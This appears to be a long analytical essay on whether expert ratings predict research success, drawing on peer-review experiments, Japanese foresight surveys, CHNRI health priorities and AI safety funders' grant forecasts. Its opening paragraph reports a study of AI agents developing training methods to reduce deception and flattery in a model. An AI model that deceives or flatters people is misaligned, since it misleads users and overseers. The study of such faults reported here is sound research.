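For some problems, trying many ideas may take less effort than predicting which will work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce faults such as deception or flattery in a model. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop one idea. After six hours of repeated trials, the agents' methods did better on average than the best human ideas. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea.

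The contest was uneven because the agents could learn from each result and try again, while each person submitted a single idea. It compared how well the ideas worked and did not test how well anyone could predict which would work. But if agents can test a method in hours, a funder loses little by backing several approaches and keeping those that succeed. This works only where a benchmark can measure success, and the study covered faults that researchers already know how to measure. Expert judgement would still matter in areas without such a benchmark, where it is also hard to check.

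### Reviewers' scores and later citations

Conference reviewers have the easier task of judging finished work, but they often disagree too. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence had two NeurIPS committees judge the same 166 papers, and the committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26 per cent (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, calculate that committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35 per cent.

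In both years, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed even less about the best work. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices. A funder who backs only the top few topics in a ranking faces a similar problem.

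Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the 2014 papers' review scores predicted their citations over the next seven years. The correlation between scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was only 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers and 0.22 among 680 rejected papers that they could trace. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

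*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) suggests that range restriction lowered the correlation among accepted papers. That probably explains part of the difference. If scores follow a bell curve and the relation is linear, a correlation of 0.22 among the lowest three-quarters of papers would correspond to about 0.15 among the top quarter. The observed correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so chance could account for some of the remaining gap.

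The reviewers also said whether a paper might have a major impact, and their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with the accepted papers' citations. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation with citations, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which later readers also find easier to use. Surveys of AI safety topics could easily record confidence, but a confident rating of a brief topic description may not be as informative.

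Later studies report different correlations between review scores and citations. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.10 among accepted NeurIPS papers from 2023. *ReviewGuard* (2026) reports 0.18 among the 1,000 most cited accepted papers in its data. Selecting the most cited papers narrows the range of citation counts, so the correlation among accepted papers in general is probably higher than 0.18.

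*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports the strongest result, from a sample of papers from ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. The correlation was 0.57 overall, 0.43 among accepted papers and 0.41 among rejected ones. The study also cites much lower correlations for ICLR in 2020, of 0.17 among papers accepted as posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers. ICLR publishes its reviews, so high scores may themselves attract some readers.

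Citation counts may also be the wrong outcome to measure if a funder hopes to change a field's direction. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) used citation patterns to estimate how far each ICLR paper from 2017 to 2025 redirected later work. Among 8,586 accepted papers, this measure had almost no relation to review scores. Rejected papers were slightly more likely than accepted ones to rank in the top tenth on this measure (10.3 per cent versus 9.5 per cent). Such measures are less familiar than citation counts, and an unusual citation pattern does not prove that a paper was important.

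### Why averages help less than they seem to

None of these studies asked researchers to predict the progress of a whole area. Reviewers are better at identifying weak papers than at ranking strong ones, which suggests that experts may also be better at identifying weak areas than at ranking strong ones. If so, a funder could use ratings to drop the least promising areas and choose among the rest in some other way. The IAPS ranking is currently a poor basis for doing this, because only three or four people rated most of the areas at the bottom.

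The formula for averaging several reviewers also shows how much it can help that luck partly cancels out across an area's projects:

correlation with an area's average result = r × √( mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) )

Here m is the number of projects in each area, ρ is the share of the variation in projects' results that comes from differences between areas, and r is the correlation we would observe if every area had unlimited projects. Suppose r is 0.5 and areas differ only modestly, so ρ is 0.05.

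| Projects per area | Correlation between ratings and average results |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.46 |

Under these assumptions, experts who could hardly predict the result of a single project could predict the average result of 20 projects fairly well. Their ratings of research areas could therefore be useful even if their ratings of individual ideas have a near-zero correlation with results.

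However, averaging removes only the luck that differs from project to project. A new kind of AI model might make a whole line of research obsolete, which would hurt every project in that area. Averaging also doesn't remove mistakes that reviewers share, such as the early preference for AI ideas in the study by Si and colleagues.

Better predictions of an area's average also do not make each grant more productive. In the example above, projects in an area rated one standard deviation above the mean would do better than the average project by about 0.11 standard deviations, whether the area has five projects or a hundred. A funder with many grants could be more confident of getting that gain, but choosing better projects within each area might bring a larger one, because 95 per cent of the variation in results is between projects in the same area.

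## What became of earlier expert priority lists

Experts in other fields rated whole research topics decades before the IAPS survey, and some of their lists are old enough to check. We can check whether a funder paid for work on a topic, whether researchers completed the work, or whether the problem behind the topic shrank. None of these outcomes guarantees the others. A well-funded vaccine trial can fail, and a disease can become less common because of cleaner water while the vaccine is still being developed.

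### Japan's forecasts since 1971

About every five years since the early 1970s, the Japanese government has asked experts to forecast science and technology over the next 30 years. Yokoo (2011) describes the method in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* Each topic is a short description of a future achievement, such as an HIV vaccine. The experts rate its importance and estimate when it will be realised. As in other Delphi studies, they answer in rounds, and the median year becomes the forecast.

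Since the fifth survey, published in 1992, the organisers have also checked what became of topics from earlier surveys. For the 2009 check, the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) had the twelve panels it had set up for the ninth survey grade each topic from the first five surveys as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. According to NISTEP, the panels had 135 members in total. Yokoo reports that about 70 per cent of the topics were at least partly realised.

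*科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study of these grades by the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research foundation, also reports the results of checks made just under 20 years after each survey was published. The table combines these results with Yokoo's counts of topics and responses.

| Survey published | Topics | Responses | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
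|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 2,482 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1,316 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1,727 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2,007 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2,385 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

If only fully realised topics count as successes, the success rate fell with every survey, from 28 to 10 per cent. If partly realised topics also count, the first survey had the lowest rate, at 64 per cent, and the fifth reached 68 per cent.

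The topics also changed. Respondents expected 24 per cent of the first survey's topics to be realised within a relatively short time, but less than 2 per cent of the fifth survey's. The share of topics about the widespread use of a technology rose from 19 to 27 per cent. The Institute for Future Engineering notes that these are hard to judge because they depend on social conditions, so panels often graded them as partly realised. The fall in fully realised topics may therefore reflect harder topics more than poorer foresight.

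These grades contain no information about funding, because the panels did not record who had paid for the work. They also don't always reflect whether a problem shrank. One of the 100 most important topics in the 1992 survey was an international data network using ISDN, a technology for digital telephone lines. Respondents expected the network by 2004. The panels graded it unrealised because an alternative technology had replaced it, although people did get international data connections through the internet.

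### Were the important topics realised more often?

Yokoo reports that topics rated low in importance were generally realised less often, with exceptions in information technology. The Institute for Future Engineering compared the average importance index (higher means more important) of topics with different grades.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 66.7 | 71.9 | 64.2 |
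| 1977 | 65.2 | 67.6 | 60.0 |
| 1982 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 61.8 |
| 1987 | 63.0 | 64.4 | 60.6 |
| 1992 | 65.3 | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| All five | 65.5 | 67.2 | 61.6 |

In every survey, the unrealised topics had the lowest average importance, but the fully realised topics never had a higher average than the partly realised ones. Important topics may be broader, so some part of them is more likely to come true. Panels may also have been reluctant to call an important topic a complete failure.

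The gap between topics that were at least partly realised and those that were not is about five points. One can convert it to a correlation:

r = (gap / s) × √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of topics at least partly realised, about 0.7, and s is the standard deviation of the importance index across topics. If s were 10 points, r would be about 0.23, and if s were 15 points, r would be about 0.15. These values of s are guesses, but they suggest that importance ratings were only weakly related to whether topics were realised.

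A weak relation between importance and realisation is unsurprising, since important goals, such as an HIV vaccine, can be very hard to achieve. Importance might predict realisation where the main obstacle is low demand. Yokoo found that topics the panels graded unrealised because of low need had tended to receive lower importance ratings in the original surveys. Respondents may have foreseen that few people would want the results.

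The predicted date is closer to the tractability rating in the IAPS survey. Yokoo reports that topics respondents expected sooner were realised more often. However, those topics also had more time to come true, which weakens this as evidence of foresight. By the 2009 check, a topic forecast for 1980 was 29 years past its due date, while one forecast for 2000 was nine years past. Yokoo did not compare predicted with actual years because the year of realisation was often hard to establish.

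Forecasts for individual topics were sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. In 1977, respondents expected a practical way to prevent the spread of cancer by 1993. In the 1992 survey, the topic appeared on two panels' lists, with forecasts of 2007 and 2011, and the ninth survey put clinical use at 2032. That fits the over-optimism that Tichy found in Delphi studies. But just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, respondents to the sixth survey expected scientists to clone livestock from body cells by 2015. Yokoo points out that a median can hide a minority who see a breakthrough coming.

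### What counts as realised

It is difficult to say how good the forecasts were because so many topics were graded as partly realised. A panel could give a topic this grade if some of its content had come true, or if it had come true on one reading of the wording but not on another. The success rate for the 1992 survey after 17 years could therefore be anything from 10 per cent, if these topics get no credit, to 68 per cent, if they get full credit. With half credit, it would be 39 per cent.

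The panels could grade leniently. They judged that 13 topics from that survey had come true more than five years early, though all 13 were only partly realised. One was that scientists would clarify the neurobiological basis of human emotion. Another was that humanity would help balance the earth's heat budget by using natural energy and producing less heat. By 2009 some relevant work existed on both, but few people would have said that either had been achieved more than five years early.

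A topic with a number in it is harder to grade generously, so a funder can learn something from it whether or not it was realised. From 1987 onwards, respondents expected large amorphous silicon solar cells to convert more than 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity, and the panels graded this unrealised in 2009. The 1982 survey had a threshold of 8 per cent for the same material, and engineers reached it.

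The panels settled each grade by discussion, according to the Japanese version of Yokoo's article, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (2010). Without separate grades from several people, nobody can calculate how often another panel would have agreed. This adds to the uncertainty, because in the NIH experiment described earlier, discussion produced agreement within panels but not between them.

The Institute for Future Engineering later used a more elaborate process to check 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys for *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023). Its researchers first searched press releases and news articles, then asked a network of experts about topics they could not settle. Experts with experience of foresight surveys made the final judgement, and the share at least partly realised was again about 70 per cent. But the rules allowed a "partly realised" grade for unclearly defined topics that had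 come true to some extent, so vague wording could still make a doubtful case count as a success.

Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, found similar problems in other old forecasts in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, its study of how accurate forecasts over ten years or more tend to be. Some of the forecasts it examined were precise, such as a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. One from 1964 was imprecise because it predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 without setting a standard of accuracy.

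Even a precisely worded forecast may be hard to check later. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources found for checking it disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Over several decades, data series end or their definitions change. A survey of AI safety topics could become hard to check within two years, because developers often retire a benchmark once models do well on it.

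Most old forecasts also lack a stated level of confidence. An expert whose predictions come true half the time did well if they gave each a 50 per cent chance, but poorly if they gave each 90 per cent. In a Japanese article, Yokoo suggests reading the 1971 forecast of cloning by 2000 to mean that about half the experts thought it possible in the long run, which is a much weaker claim than the date implies. The IAPS survey did not collect probabilities either.

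It is also hard to tell whether the forecasters were skilled or the questions were easy. Someone who predicted that every Japanese topic would be at least partly realised would have been right about 70 per cent of the time without knowing any science. The organisers could have raised that figure by choosing safer topics, and they lowered it by including some deliberately ambitious ones and some technologies that could not all succeed together. A fairer test would compare the experts with a baseline, such as forecasts by educated non-specialists about the same topics at the same time.

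Open Philanthropy adds that forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, since few organisers planned to check the results. Without an experiment, it is also hard to tell which methods or people made some forecasts better. The funder commissioned a study that aimed to check at least 400 long-range forecasts, but found the results hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

Philip Tetlock's study of expert political judgement avoided many of these problems. Its questions had answer options that covered every possibility without overlapping, so Tetlock could compare experts with random guessing. Accuracy declined towards chance for forecasts of about three to five years, though Open Philanthropy considers the decline smaller than people often claim. But even this study may be weak evidence about a funder's forecasts, because its questions were about topics such as elections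 and defence spending.

### Ranking research questions in global health

In health research, experts have often rated questions explicitly to guide funding. The best-known method comes from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI). In *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, Rudan (2025), who led the method's development, calls it the most widely used approach to setting health research priorities.

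Organisers first define the population, the disease, the time available and the kind of risk that funders accept. Experts then propose research questions, often 100 to 200 in total after the organisers merge similar ones. The experts judge each question on five criteria, answering yes or no, and in some exercises they can also answer "informed maybe". They leave a question blank if they don't know enough to judge it. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 100 per cent, and the standard formula takes a simple average:

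research priority score = (answerability + effectiveness + deliverability + burden reduction + equity) / 5

Answerability is the chance that research can answer the question. Effectiveness and deliverability concern the treatment or programme that might result, including whether people could afford it. The last two criteria are how much it could reduce disease and whether it would help disadvantaged groups. Funders or members of the public can give some criteria more weight.

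The formula adds the criteria, so a question can score well despite a fatal weakness. If every expert said that research could not answer a question but answered yes on the other four criteria, the question would still score 80 per cent. Multiplying the criteria, as the promise score does, would penalise such a weakness more heavily. Adding makes sense when criteria are separate benefits, as equity and burden reduction partly are, but here the other benefits depend on answering the question.

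The scores also measure how many experts are optimistic, not how much good they expect. Even if 90 per cent of experts answer yes on burden reduction, they may all expect only a small reduction. None of the five standard criteria covers the cost of the research or how much money it already receives, so the score cannot show the return on an extra dollar.

Rudan reports that rankings become very stable with 45 to 55 scorers. In the first national exercise, in South Africa, six people scored 63 ideas. Five exercises for the World Health Organization (WHO) on major causes of child death each had 13 to 45 scorers. Those panels were mostly larger than the groups that rated each area in the IAPS survey. A stable ranking can still be inaccurate, and the scorers in a CHNRI exercise usually judge a list that includes their own proposals.

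The time limit also influenced the rankings. In the WHO exercises, experts judged which research could reduce child deaths by 2015, and their top priorities were largely about getting existing treatments to more children. Research on a new vaccine might have ranked higher with a 30-year limit. The two-year limit in the IAPS survey may have had a similar effect.

### Whether funders paid for the top questions

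The WHO met funders in Geneva in March 2009 to find out whether anyone would fund its priorities. Sixteen representatives of funding organisations took part anonymously. They saw the ten top-ranked questions for each of the five causes of death, 50 in all, which were roughly the top 5 per cent of the ideas that experts had scored (Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2016, *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*).

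For each cause, the representatives ranked the ten questions by how likely their organisation was to fund them, then divided an imaginary $100 among the questions. An even split would have given each question $10, but the averages ranged from $2.50 to $20.10. Four of the 50 questions clearly stood out. They concerned community workers' treatment of chest infections, barriers to the use of rehydration drinks, ways to promote home care such as breastfeeding, and routine visits to newborns.

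Unlike the researchers, the funders' representatives also considered novelty, value for money, the strength of the research teams and how a project fitted their earlier investments, so a high CHNRI score did not ensure that a question appealed to them. They saw only top-ranked questions, so the meeting could not show whether they would have liked lower-ranked ones any less.

Dividing imaginary money also doesn't show that funders would pay for a study, since the representatives did not speak officially for their organisations and did not have to pay for anything. Rudan writes that the WHO lists "directed global funding" towards priority research. But the 2016 paper by Rudan and colleagues described tools to detect such an effect on funders' decisions as a challenge for future years. Supporting the stronger claim would require comparing grants for high- and low-ranked questions before and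 after publication, and then checking which studies produced an answer.

Child deaths fell in the years before 2015. Vaccines, rising incomes and treatments that already existed all contributed, so the fall does not show that the priority questions were the right ones. Research on some of the questions may have helped, but showing this would require tracing a study's findings to changes in health programmes and then estimating how many deaths those changes prevented.

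The James Lind Alliance in the United Kingdom gives patients and carers a much larger role. Since 2004 it has brought them together with clinicians to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a health condition. Participants gather questions through surveys, check whether research has already answered them, and settle the final order in a workshop. The Alliance has no formula comparable to CHNRI's, so an evaluator could not test whether a question with twice the score brought twice the benefit.

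An evaluator could still compare the questions in a top ten with those that reached the workshop but narrowly missed the list. If more of the top ten received grants, the reason might only be that funders had read the list. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, which supports the alliance, has invited applications on the alliance's priorities. Completed studies would be stronger evidence than grants, and improvements in patients' health would be stronger still, but both take longer to appear and have more possible causes.

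### When a list causes the progress it predicts

A list can seem to predict progress because it attracted the money that produced it. Suppose experts rate 100 topics but have no idea which will succeed, so their ratings are no better than chance. Every topic has a 50 per cent chance of success, which extra money raises to 70 per cent. A funder who trusts the ratings gives extra money to 40 of the 50 high-rated topics and only ten of the 50 low-rated ones. The expected number of successes would be:

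| | High-rated topics | Low-rated topics |
|---|---|---|
| With extra money | 28 of 40 | 7 of 10 |
| Without extra money | 5 of 10 | 20 of 40 |
| All topics | 33 of 50 | 27 of 50 |

In every row but the bottom one, topics with the same funding did equally well whatever their rating, so the experts had no foresight. An evaluator who saw only the bottom row might conclude that they had some, because high-rated topics succeeded 66 per cent of the time and low-rated ones 54 per cent. The funder would also have had 60 successes in total by choosing the same number of topics at random.

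The Japanese surveys could have had this effect. NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024) explains that policymakers and funding agencies should be able to consult the latest survey when they set research goals. NISTEP also says it carried out the eighth survey in direct coordination with the government bodies preparing the country's next science and technology plan. Both statements concern later surveys than those whose topics the panels have graded, so it is unclear how much funding the early lists influenced. But if they influenced some, the surveys themselves may have caused part of the weak relation between importance and realisation.

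The reverse error can occur if a government concentrates its money on low-rated topics because others neglect them. Those topics may then catch up, making accurate ratings look useless. Comparing topics that received similar funding helps with both errors, but it can still mislead if funders made exceptions for unusually good teams. Lotteries and the other designs described earlier deal with that problem more reliably.

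For lists that are decades old, the missing information is mostly about funding, including whether funders used the list at all. A rise in grants for a listed topic can be misleading, because applicants may use the list's wording to describe work they had already planned.

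## What AI safety funders' forecasts and reviews show

A funder can keep the record that most old priority lists lack, because it knows which projects it paid for and can write down beforehand what it expects from each. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety research, has recorded numerical forecasts about its grants and other decisions since early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the accuracy of these forecasts.

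### What staff predicted about their grants

When Open Philanthropy's staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions to the internal write-up, each with a probability and a date. In Prieto's examples, one investigator estimated a 70 per cent chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by January 2018. Another estimated an 80 per cent chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, and a third a 75 per cent chance that a trusted expert would consider the work "very good" after two years. The person who made a prediction usually scores it, often when the grant comes up for renewal.

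By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions across all the funder's causes, which range from farm animal welfare to AI. Of these, 1,345 had come due. Staff had marked 743 of those as true or false and set aside 115, some because the wording was too vague to judge. They had not yet scored the other 487.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
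| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the events they give a 70 per cent chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Prieto concludes that Open Philanthropy is reasonably well calibrated except above 90 per cent, where there were only eight predictions. The table may understate overconfidence, because predictions of exactly 80 per cent are in the 70–80 row and people like round numbers. If most predictions in that row were 80s, its 69 per cent success rate reflects more overconfidence than it appears to.

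In the comments on Open Philanthropy's forum version of the analysis, a reader pointed out that unlikely events had happened more often than forecast and likely ones less often, so the errors at both ends of the scale fit the same pattern. Prieto replied by fitting a straight line to the ten points, which would have a slope of 1 if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. The 95 per cent interval for the slope ran from 0.77 to just under 1, so staff were probably a little overconfident.

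### Telling successes from failures

Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. Suppose a funder makes ten grants and five succeed. One forecaster gave every grant a 50 per cent chance. Another gave five grants an 80 per cent chance and the other five a 20 per cent chance. Four of the grants rated at 80 per cent succeeded, as did one of those rated at 20 per cent. Both forecasters were perfectly calibrated, but only the second forecaster could have helped the funder choose between the grants.

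The Brier score, the average squared error that Rastogi and colleagues used for authors' predictions, shows the difference. The first forecaster is always off by 0.5 and scores 0.25. The second is off by 0.2 on eight grants and by 0.8 on two, which gives a better score of (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10, or 0.16. The score has three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + b × (1 − b)

Here b is the share of all predictions that come true. Resolution measures how much the success rates at different stated probabilities differ from b. The second forecaster's success rates of 0.8 and 0.2 are each 0.3 away from b = 0.5, so resolution is 0.3², or 0.09, and the score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16.

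Open Philanthropy's predictions had a Brier score of 0.217, the sum of 0.004 for calibration error and 0.250 for the uncertainty of the outcomes, minus 0.037 for resolution. Resolution was about 15 per cent of its 0.250 maximum, so the forecasts accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in outcomes. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38, much higher than the 0.09 that Fang and colleagues found between NIH reviewers' scores and the output of funded grants.

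This comparison favours the funder, however, because NIH scores rank similar proposals on one scale, while these predictions cover events of very different difficulty. An investigator who gives a 90 per cent chance that one grantee will hire an analyst and a 10 per cent chance that another will get a law changed may have good resolution without knowing which grant is better. Prieto does not report a fairer test, which would compare answers to the same question across many grants, such as whether a trusted expert will think highly of the work.

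Luke Muehlhauser attributes the low resolution to staff making most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto is unsure whether more accuracy would be worth the extra time. A forum reader suggested that staff might choose to forecast the events they are least certain about, which would also lower resolution. Another worried that staff might prefer easy questions. Open Philanthropy was experimenting with letting other people suggest the questions, but Prieto saw obstacles, including confidential information and investigators' lack of time.

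About half of the predictions covered two years or less, which is also the period the IAPS respondents considered. Longer forecasts were no less accurate, perhaps because staff avoided forecasting distant events that looked unpredictable.

### What the forecasts leave out

Prieto gives no separate score for AI safety. Three-quarters of the funder's focus areas scored below 0.25, which is better than a constant forecast of 50 per cent would normally score. The other quarter did no better than that constant forecast, and AI safety could be in either group.

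The larger problem is that staff predicted outcomes such as hiring on time, publishing a paper or winning a renewal, all of which a grantee can achieve without making any AI system safer. To forecast a reduction in risk, an investigator would also have to estimate how much each milestone lowers the chance of harm, and that estimate may never be tested. The funder also partly controls some of the outcomes. An investigator who predicts that Open Philanthropy will want to renew a grant may later help decide whether it does. Predicting a trusted expert's opinion is less circular, but the expert may overlook the same things as the investigator. Prieto also could not test for optimism, because only 2 per cent of predictions were about something bad happening.

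Funders in other fields can forecast outcomes closer to the final benefit. In January 2022, the charity evaluator GiveWell forecast a 60 per cent chance that, by April 2023, it would still estimate a water-treatment programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash (GiveWell, 2024). But it had too little new data to update the estimate by then, so it could not score the forecast on time. Of the 660 grant forecasts that GiveWell made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had results when it reviewed them. AI safety has no agreed unit comparable to the value of a cash transfer, so a similar forecast would be even harder to score.

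Coefficient Giving does not seem to have published a newer analysis, and its website still showed the 2022 figures in June 2026. It reports that its grantmakers still often make forecasts about grants. In March 2026 it closed the fund that supported forecasting by others, but it still makes some forecasting grants from other funds.

### Comparing nine AI safety grants

Outsiders can also check a funder's choices by estimating, some years later, what each grant was worth. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six friends and colleagues to do this for nine grants. He chose people who knew something about AI safety and whose judgement he trusted. They estimated the value of each grant rather than the project it funded, so a grant to a successful project could be worth little if the project would have found money elsewhere.

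The judges first compared grants in pairs, giving answers such as "A is 1 to 10 times as valuable as B", and an app combined the answers into one scale. Five of the judges also made a second set of estimates. They sorted the grants into groups, compared each grant with a reference grant from its group, and then compared the reference grants with a year's work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher.

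The same judge often gave incompatible answers under the two methods. In 19 of the 45 cases (five judges and nine grants), the two 90 per cent intervals did not overlap. The number of such cases per judge ranged from one to six. The IAPS survey asked each question only once, so nobody knows how often its respondents would have contradicted themselves.

The five judges who had used both methods then gave a single best guess for the value of each grant, and Sempere scaled each judge's guesses to add up to 100. One judge's scaled guess for a grant for research on AI politics at Oxford University was 71, which was 3.3 times that judge's next-highest guess. Many judges thought a single grant accounted for most of the total value and several others were worth almost nothing.

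After an hour's discussion, the judges made new estimates by dividing about 100 points among the grants. Sempere found these estimates fairly similar. All six judges' ranges for the Oxford grant overlapped, but only between 48 and 54, and one range, from 0.1 to 1,000, was wide enough to overlap with almost any other. Another judge's range started at −16, which allows for the possibility that the grant did harm. Sempere considers the convergence a weak sign of accuracy and accepts that social pressure could have caused it. He suggests asking a separate group to repeat the exercise. This would be a useful check because discussion did not make separate NIH panels agree with each other.

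The judges had also read the same briefing, which included some of Sempere's opinions, and several worked in the same professional circles as the grantees. The judges might share the views that led Open Philanthropy to make the grants. A second group of judges would help most if it included people who doubted the funder's strategy.

For important decisions, Sempere recommends estimating each step between a grant and a reduction in risk. He tried this for the Oxford group later known as GovAI. He guessed a 12 per cent chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30 per cent chance that it would then be built in Britain, and a 90 per cent chance that DeepMind would build it. He also guessed that GovAI's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 55 per cent. He put the resulting reduction in existential risk at 0.081 per cent, or 0.52 per cent when he replaced the single numbers with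 ranges.

The first set of guesses multiplies to about 0.16 per cent (0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05), twice his figure. His main argument for the method is that writing down each step lets readers find such mistakes, and a rating of 4 out of 5 for importance is harder to check because it shows no steps. But writing down the steps does not make the guesses reliable. He based the five-point improvement, the guess that matters most here, largely on GovAI's director having taken a senior job at DeepMind.

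The whole experiment took 20 to 40 hours. Sempere estimates that effective altruist funders make 300 to 1,000 grants a year, and that the equivalent of half to two full-time staff could evaluate them all at that rate.

### How the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees did

The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, many of them to individuals. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed 23 grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds and left out five others because of possible conflicts of interest.

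| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48 per cent), which received 41 per cent of the money, did at least as well as expected. Sempere mentions a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, which is lower than the table suggests. Depending on how the six unclear grants performed, the share of successful grants could be anywhere from 48 to 74 per cent. Sempere relied mainly on brief internet searches, and some of the grantees among those six had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

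A grant counted as successful if the grantee achieved the grant's purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. One of the two grants Sempere describes publicly gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Sempere judged it more successful than expected because average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. He adds that its real value is still uncertain, since it depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change. The other grant, of $50,000, kept a community centre in Moscow open.

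Six grants exceeded the fund's expectations and six fell short, so those expectations were not obviously too high or too low. But counting grants gives every success the same weight. Many judges in the 2022 experiment believed that one grant produces most of the value. If they were right, a fund could choose well even if most of its grants failed.

The review also can't show whether the fund's judgements predicted success, because it didn't compare accepted applicants with rejected ones or compare the scores of those accepted. According to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), managers chose the April 2019 grants by voting independently and then discussing them. Anyone with access to the votes could check whether the grants with the most support did best. Sempere found that people who had already done similar work were more likely to succeed, so a simple rule based on track records might have predicted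 some of the results.

The Long-Term Future Fund has since created a good opportunity for such a test. In 2023 it reported that it had raised its minimum rating for grants at the end of 2022. If its ratings were consistent, the new minimum would have excluded 28 per cent of the grants it made earlier in 2022. A study could compare the results of those grants with those of the higher-rated 72 per cent, but its reviewers would have to judge the results without seeing the ratings.

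### How recent calls chose their areas

Several newer programmes could provide evidence about whole research areas. The most useful may be the $40 million call that Open Philanthropy opened in early 2025. Open Philanthropy says in *A Call for AI Safety Research* that it chose the call's 21 research areas in consultation with its technical advisers. It warns that the list is biased towards areas its grant evaluators know and is not meant to contain the objectively most important ones.

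Open Philanthropy also ranked the areas in its call. It marked eight as favourites, including tests of methods for controlling AI systems and practical uses of interpretability. It set a higher bar for three others, including new approaches to aligning superintelligent AI, and left the remaining ten unmarked. Applications closed in April 2025, a month before O'Brien and colleagues published their ranking, so the published ranking cannot have shaped the list.

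Those marks are recorded predictions of a sort, and someone could later compare progress in the three groups. The higher bar would complicate the comparison because projects that cleared it should be unusually good. Grants in the three disfavoured areas could therefore do well even if the advisers were right about the areas. To correct for this, Coefficient would need to compare projects that its evaluators had rated equally highly.

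Coefficient does not appear to have published results by area, and many of the projects are probably unfinished. The call allowed projects to run for up to two years, and other grants are on a similar schedule. The University of Waterloo announced a two-year, $412,500 AI safety grant in December 2025 (*Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*), so that work should continue until about the end of 2027.

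*Coefficient Giving*, a page by the research training programme MATS, describes how trainees on Coefficient's technical team help prepare some of its choices in writing. They assess possible projects for importance, neglectedness and tractability. When they draft new funding calls, they also review literature and consult outside experts. If the team kept the assessments and added a forecast to each, it could later check them against the projects' results.

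For the British government's Alignment Project, UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The 41 shortlisted projects that it turned down are a natural comparison group, since all 101 had passed the first stage. Some of the 41 will find other funders, so an evaluator could also see what they produced without the grant. The project made its first awards in February 2026, too recently for an evaluator to learn much from research results.

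The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees after calls for proposals on four broad themes: biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. With so few grants per theme, one outstanding or failed project could determine how successful a theme appears.

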